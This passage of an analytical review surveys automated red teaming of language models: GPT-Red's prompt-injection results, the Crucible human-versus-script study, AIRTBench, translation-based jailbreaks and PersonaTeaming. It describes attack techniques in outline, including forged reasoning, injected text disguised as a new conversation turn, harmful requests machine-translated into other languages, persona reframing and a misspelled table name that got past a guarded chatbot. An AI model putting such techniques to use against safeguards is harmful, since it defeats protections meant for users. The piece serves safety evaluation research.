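| GPT-Red's direct injections | The scenarios | 0.05 |
| GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | The scenarios | Under 4 |
| Forged reasoning, from a specialised attacker | The particular attacks | 4.1 |
| Held-out indirect injections | The strongest attacks, whole datasets, or all coding tasks | 11 to almost 50 |
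| Human attacks from the contest | The attacks and their authors | 0 |

The fourth row is the most informative about attacks unlike those in training. For part of this test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. These tests are deliberately hard, and labelling errors make a perfect score impossible on some of them. Still, a model that fails on one in 2,000 attacks in one test can fail on more than one in ten in another.

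The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because people wrote those attacks against earlier models and couldn't revise them for GPT-5.6. Even against GPT-5.1, human attacks had succeeded in only 13 per cent of scenarios.

Some measured failures also aren't safety problems. For example, OpenAI's attackers found a class of attack that exploits ambiguous rules. If the developer bans special symbols and the user asks for an answer in Chinese, the checking program may count the Chinese characters as a violation.

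Comparisons between releases can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because each model also differs from the last in other ways. The improvement against forged-reasoning attacks is probably the strongest evidence of a large effect. GPT-5.1, which had some robustness training but was not trained on attacks from a strong automated red teamer, resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent.

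### Rewarding new techniques at Google

Google encourages variety more directly. According to *AutoPI*'s summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), its red-teaming system rewards fundamentally different ways of manipulating the model and gives no credit for new wording alone. By this second-hand account, Google has not published its list of techniques or said how many the system covered, so outsiders can't check how different they are.

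*AutoPI* also cites a result from Google's report on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model held out in 60 per cent of scenarios against an attacker that could make 150 attempts with any technique, but in only 36 per cent when the attacker had to disguise the injected text as a new turn in the conversation. The first attacker could use that technique too but evidently didn't make full use of it, so a model's resistance to a general attacker can depend on which techniques the attacker underuses.

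### From one attacker to robustness

Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacks of kind c. An attacker can choose the kind that works best, so the model's robustness is the lowest R(c) over all kinds. A test covers only some kinds, and

lowest R(c) among the kinds tested ≥ lowest R(c) among all kinds

A test can overstate robustness even if its attacker is very strong at the kinds of attack it uses. Most of the twelve published defences that *AutoPI* discusses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed over 90 per cent of the time once attackers adapted to them.

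Training on too few kinds of attack can make other kinds more successful. *AutoPI* describes an experiment that added machine-generated attacks to a model's training, most of them based on two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool output, early versions became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted in. However, research on jailbreaks suggests that covering more attack skills improves resistance to unseen attacks, even when the number of training examples stays the same. This supports using varied generated prompts, but it doesn't support assuming that any large set will work.

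A model can also resist attacks by becoming less useful. An assistant that refused to read web pages would never follow instructions planted in them, but it also couldn't summarise a page. Self-play can discourage this by rewarding the defender for finishing its task, as GPT-Red's training does. To check for over-refusal, Diao and colleagues wrote 300 harmless prompts in the style of attacks, which a model should answer if it has learned to recognise harm and not just aggressive wording. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and that its staff tested the model for over-refusal, but its public account gives no figures. The claim fits the results from *TriPlay-RL*, but it needs figures to support it, because even a small rise in refusals would affect many users.

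GPT-Red also has known gaps. Wallace and colleagues trained it less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on other injections. Its threat model for indirect injection also limits it to one tool response or a few files, which excludes attackers who could plant text in several places at once.

OpenAI also uses other methods alongside GPT-Red. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, it reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single processor) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. It also used human experts and outside testers, and says it will keep running automated red teaming after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI staff reproduce it, add a mitigation and test again.

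## Do automated methods find what people find, and what work is left for people?

Comparisons between people and programs have given mixed results so far. Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red broke 84 per cent of a contest's scenarios, while people broke 13 per cent. Perez and colleagues' automatically generated questions were about as varied as crowdworkers' questions, but Lin and colleagues write in their survey that people produce more varied attacks. Crucible, a free website of AI security puzzles run by the company Dreadnode, provides data on many more people attacking the same targets, some by hand and some with programs.

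### The Crucible study

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. In many of the puzzles, the player has to extract a secret string from a language model. In others, the player has to make the model print an exact phrase or trick it into running a forbidden command. Players can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, and the site supplies example code for this. "Automated" therefore means that a person used a script, a much looser sense than in most of the systems described so far.

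Players didn't say which method they used, so the researchers inferred it. They divided each player's messages into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes, and labelled the sessions in three stages.

1. Simple rules settled the clear cases. A session with more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated. One with ten messages or fewer counted as manual.
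2. A classifier trained on these labels looked for other sessions that might be automated. It relied mainly on the number of messages, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
3. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the suspicious sessions, and a session counted as automated if either model thought it was.

This process labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o flagged 881 sessions and Claude only 580. Mulla and colleagues also think they probably mistook some people who typed at a steady pace for automated sessions.

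They then treated each player's work on each puzzle as one case, and counted the case as automated if any session in it was automated.

| How the player worked on the puzzle | Cases | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,280 | 47.6 |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5 |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9 |
| With both (hybrid) | 187 | 63.1 |

The 347 automated cases are 5.2 per cent of the total. (The paper describes 5.2 per cent as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another, but it matches the share of cases.)

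Mulla and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach, in which people think of a strategy and a program tries the variations. This may be good advice, even though hybrid attempts succeeded less often in their data than automation alone. Many of the hybrid players had probably turned to a script because they had failed to solve the puzzle by hand. If so, the lower success rate is weak evidence against the approach.

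### What the gap shows

Chouldechova and colleagues compare claims about attack methods to claims about medical treatments. In their example, researchers assign patients to the old or new treatment at random, so that the two groups are otherwise alike. Crucible's players chose for themselves whether to automate. Those who did could program, or at least adapt some code, and cared enough about the puzzle to make the effort.

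The labels make this worse because the rules count someone who loses interest after three messages as a manual failure and any session of 1,001 messages as automated. The comparison is therefore partly between people who gave up and people who didn't. Many players were casual; the median player sent 18 messages in total, and 41 per cent of players never solved anything. The labels also create a bias in the other direction, because a player who solves a puzzle in a few minutes has no reason to write a script, so easy wins count as manual.

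The players who automated are unlikely to have done better because they chose easier puzzles. If they had solved each puzzle only as often as the players who worked by hand, they would have succeeded about 48 per cent of the time, based on the paper's figures for each puzzle. That is almost exactly the manual average. Automated work also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the scripts and how much from the skill and persistence of the people running them.

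### Where people were faster

Among players who succeeded, the median time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper reports this as a 5.2-fold difference, although those two figures differ nearly eightfold. Some of the manual advantage comes from the labelling, because any session that solved a puzzle within ten messages was classed as manual. The times also include any breaks between a player's first message and the solution, so someone who failed by hand on Monday and succeeded with a script on Friday would be recorded as taking four days.

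On the puzzle whatistheflag4, people took 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 with automation. On popcorn, in which a chatbot guards a table in a database, they took 167 minutes by hand and 82 with automation. Mulla and colleagues suggest that programs are better suited to systematic search, and people to problems that need a creative leap. They class whatistheflag4 as a systematic puzzle, yet it was solved faster by hand, so these examples don't fit that division very well. The manual time for popcorn is also odd, because their table shows nobody solving that puzzle by hand alone.

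People working by hand had a higher success rate than those using automation on five puzzles, but only about 2 to 17 players used automation on each of those.

Two of the transcripts are more informative than the averages. In one, a script sent 614 messages to the popcorn chatbot, and only the last one, which happened to misspell the name of the forbidden table, worked. In the other, a person got a model to reveal its secret on the twelfth try by framing the request as a guessing game. Few people would probably persist through 613 failures. The guessing game is a less convincing example of something only people can do, since PAIR and its successors routinely find similar reframings.

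### Why people and programs are hard to compare

Even if a study assigned methods at random, its results would depend on which people took part. Open contests attract both experts and beginners, and the beginners lower the average success rate. On brig1, one of Crucible's hardest puzzles, 14 of 311 players succeeded. A researcher could report this as a 4.5 per cent success rate for people or as evidence that people can solve the puzzle.

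People also take much longer than programs over each attempt, because they write slowly and think between messages. They therefore compare better with programs when researchers count messages rather than hours. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *AIRTBench*, ran twelve language models as autonomous attackers on 70 Crucible puzzles and reported that the models were sometimes more than 5,000 times faster than people. But the average human time for one puzzle, brig1, was 2,440 hours, or over three months, which makes sense only if it includes nights, weekends and other time away from the puzzle.

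Automated sessions also involve more attempts than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 messages per automated session and 8 per manual session. The first figure can't be right, because 868 sessions of that length would contain nearly twice as many messages as the whole dataset. Their other totals imply an average of about 72, which is still nine times the manual average. But a crowd has the advantage that several hundred people make several hundred separate starts, while a program that researchers run once makes only one, and its results can vary a good deal from run to run. People also put more effort into some puzzles than others.

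With those cautions, AIRTBench gives some idea of whether automated methods find what people find. The models generally got ten runs at each puzzle, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70. None of the twelve models solved extractor2, although 99 of 444 people did. A model as good as the average player would have had about an 8 per cent chance of failing all ten runs, so it is very unlikely that all twelve failed through bad luck alone. No model solved brig1 either, but this is weaker evidence, because a model as good as the average player there would fail all ten runs more than half the time. Only 4 of 69 people solved turtle, but three models solved it once each.

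The overlap was therefore large but incomplete. The models were from early 2025, and current ones would presumably solve more. Purpura and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Nathaniel Li and colleagues that human panels were far better than the automated methods then tested at attacks spread over several conversation turns. Several automated methods for such attacks have appeared since, so that gap may have closed too.

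### Harms that aren't on the list

Every Crucible puzzle has a goal that somebody chose in advance. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that studies like Mulla and colleagues' therefore measure only how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms. A program can search that list better than people do and still be unable to detect that harms are missing from it. Gaikwad compares this to cryptography, where researchers concentrated on the mathematics of bank security. Better mathematical attacks would not have revealed that nearly all the fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures.

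He supports the argument with a small test. He sent 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English replies were unsafe, but 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3 per cent) were. A small version of Llama Guard judged the replies, and no native speaker checked its verdicts, so the exact rate is unreliable.

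The test supports the claim that success in English is a poor guide to success in other languages. It is weaker evidence that programs can't extend the list, because researchers already knew that translation could defeat safety training. The test also took about two hours on a laptop. Once a person had decided to look at other languages, programs did the translating, attacking and judging.

I would separate new attacks from new harms here.

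Automated methods find new attacks. Wallace and colleagues say that the forged-reasoning injection was new when GPT-Red found it, though other researchers discovered it at about the same time. But people had already chosen which failures to look for, such as leaking private data. Language models can suggest goals too, as one did for Beutel and colleagues. Someone still has to judge whether those suggestions cover the failures that affect the product's users.

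### Giving the attacker a persona

*PersonaTeaming* tries to widen the range of people that an automated attacker represents. It starts with RainbowPlus, the method that keeps many prompts in each cell of its map, and adds a description of a person to the instructions for rewriting a prompt. The researchers wrote four personas by hand: two experts at manipulating models (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). If the goal were to announce that the reader had won a car, the strategist might write about a campaign giveaway and the mother about a school raffle.

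The program can also write its own personas. It proposes one to suit the prompt and has a language model score how well it fits. The new persona replaces the current one if it scores at least as well. Accepting ties helps prevent the program from using the same persona too often.

The researchers tested each version on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, calculated on single words, so a higher score means more varied wording.

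| Version | Success (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3 | 0.59 |
| With the political strategist | 21.0 | 0.55 |
| With the historical revisionist | 25.7 | 0.58 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 14.3 | 0.57 |
| With the yoga instructor | 13.3 | 0.63 |
| With generated experts | 22.3 | 0.63 |
| With generated ordinary users | 16.0 | 0.67 |

Expert personas made the attacks more successful, and generated personas made the wording more varied. GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and judged the replies, so some of the recorded successes may be judging errors. The results also don't show that personas widen the range of harms tested, because every prompt began as one of up to 150 HarmBench requests. The personas changed who seemed to be asking, which is still worth testing because a model should refuse a harmful request whoever makes it.

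The researchers then built an interface that let people write their own personas, and watched 11 industry practitioners use it. Each participant spent about 10 minutes attacking a model by hand, 10 using Rainbow Teaming's categories and 30 using personas. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I" than when writing about an invented character, and one said the first person "felt too close".

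All the participants said that the program took their own personas in directions they wouldn't have thought of. Several used its suggestions when they were stuck, without following them closely. One participant said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. The participants broadly agreed that the program shouldn't replace human testers.

Participants who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The researchers conclude that editing is the better use of time. With only 11 participants, this is weak evidence, and the cause could run the other way, since people have good reason to keep editing a prompt that has nearly worked. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order, with personas last and for longest, so the study can't separate the benefit of personas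 from that of practice.

### The work that remains

People still choose which harms to search for. Jung and colleagues, for example, picked the ten types for X-AgentRed. Three *PersonaTeaming* participants wanted to add real incidents their own teams had collected, which a general list of harms would not contain.

Most searches also need examples to start from. *PersonaTeaming* used four handwritten personas as well as HarmBench's requests, and GPTFuzzer began with 77 jailbreaks written by people. Sometimes people sort the program's output instead. Purpura and colleagues describe AART, a 2023 system in which people help select relevant attacks and remove those unlikely to work.

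People often have to specify goals one at a time. For example, OpenAI's staff gave GPT-Red three separate objectives for its attack on the office vending machine.

Someone has to write a judge's instructions and revise them when an attacker learns to exploit them. Wallace and colleagues used a scoring guide for GPT-Red's jailbreaks, but they also had to reject attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. *PersonaTeaming* gave the model that scored personas four criteria, including whether a persona offered an unusual angle on the request.

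Finally, people check the results. For *SynChain* (2026), which attacks agents that operate computers, human reviewers examined 100 records without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and in the other four the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also relies on experts to audit a sample and estimate the rate of false alarms. GPT-5.6 got a perfect score against human attacks from the contest only after a person inspected its one apparent failure and found that the grader had made a mistake.

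Automation therefore removes most of the labour of writing prompts and shifts much of the remaining work to tasks such as writing instructions for a judge, which take much less work per attack. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to write each of their 38,961 attacks, whereas one set of judge instructions can be used to score any number. The remaining work grows with the number of products, languages and kinds of harm, but hardly at all with the number of prompts.

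It is harder to assess how much creative work is left for people, because programs now invent some of their own tactics. People still do most of the work of deciding what should count as a failure, but this takes knowledge of the product and its users more than ingenuity. It is unclear how many hours people spend on all this, partly because studies tend not to count them. In Crucible, for instance, timing started with a player's first message, so it left out any time spent writing the script beforehand.
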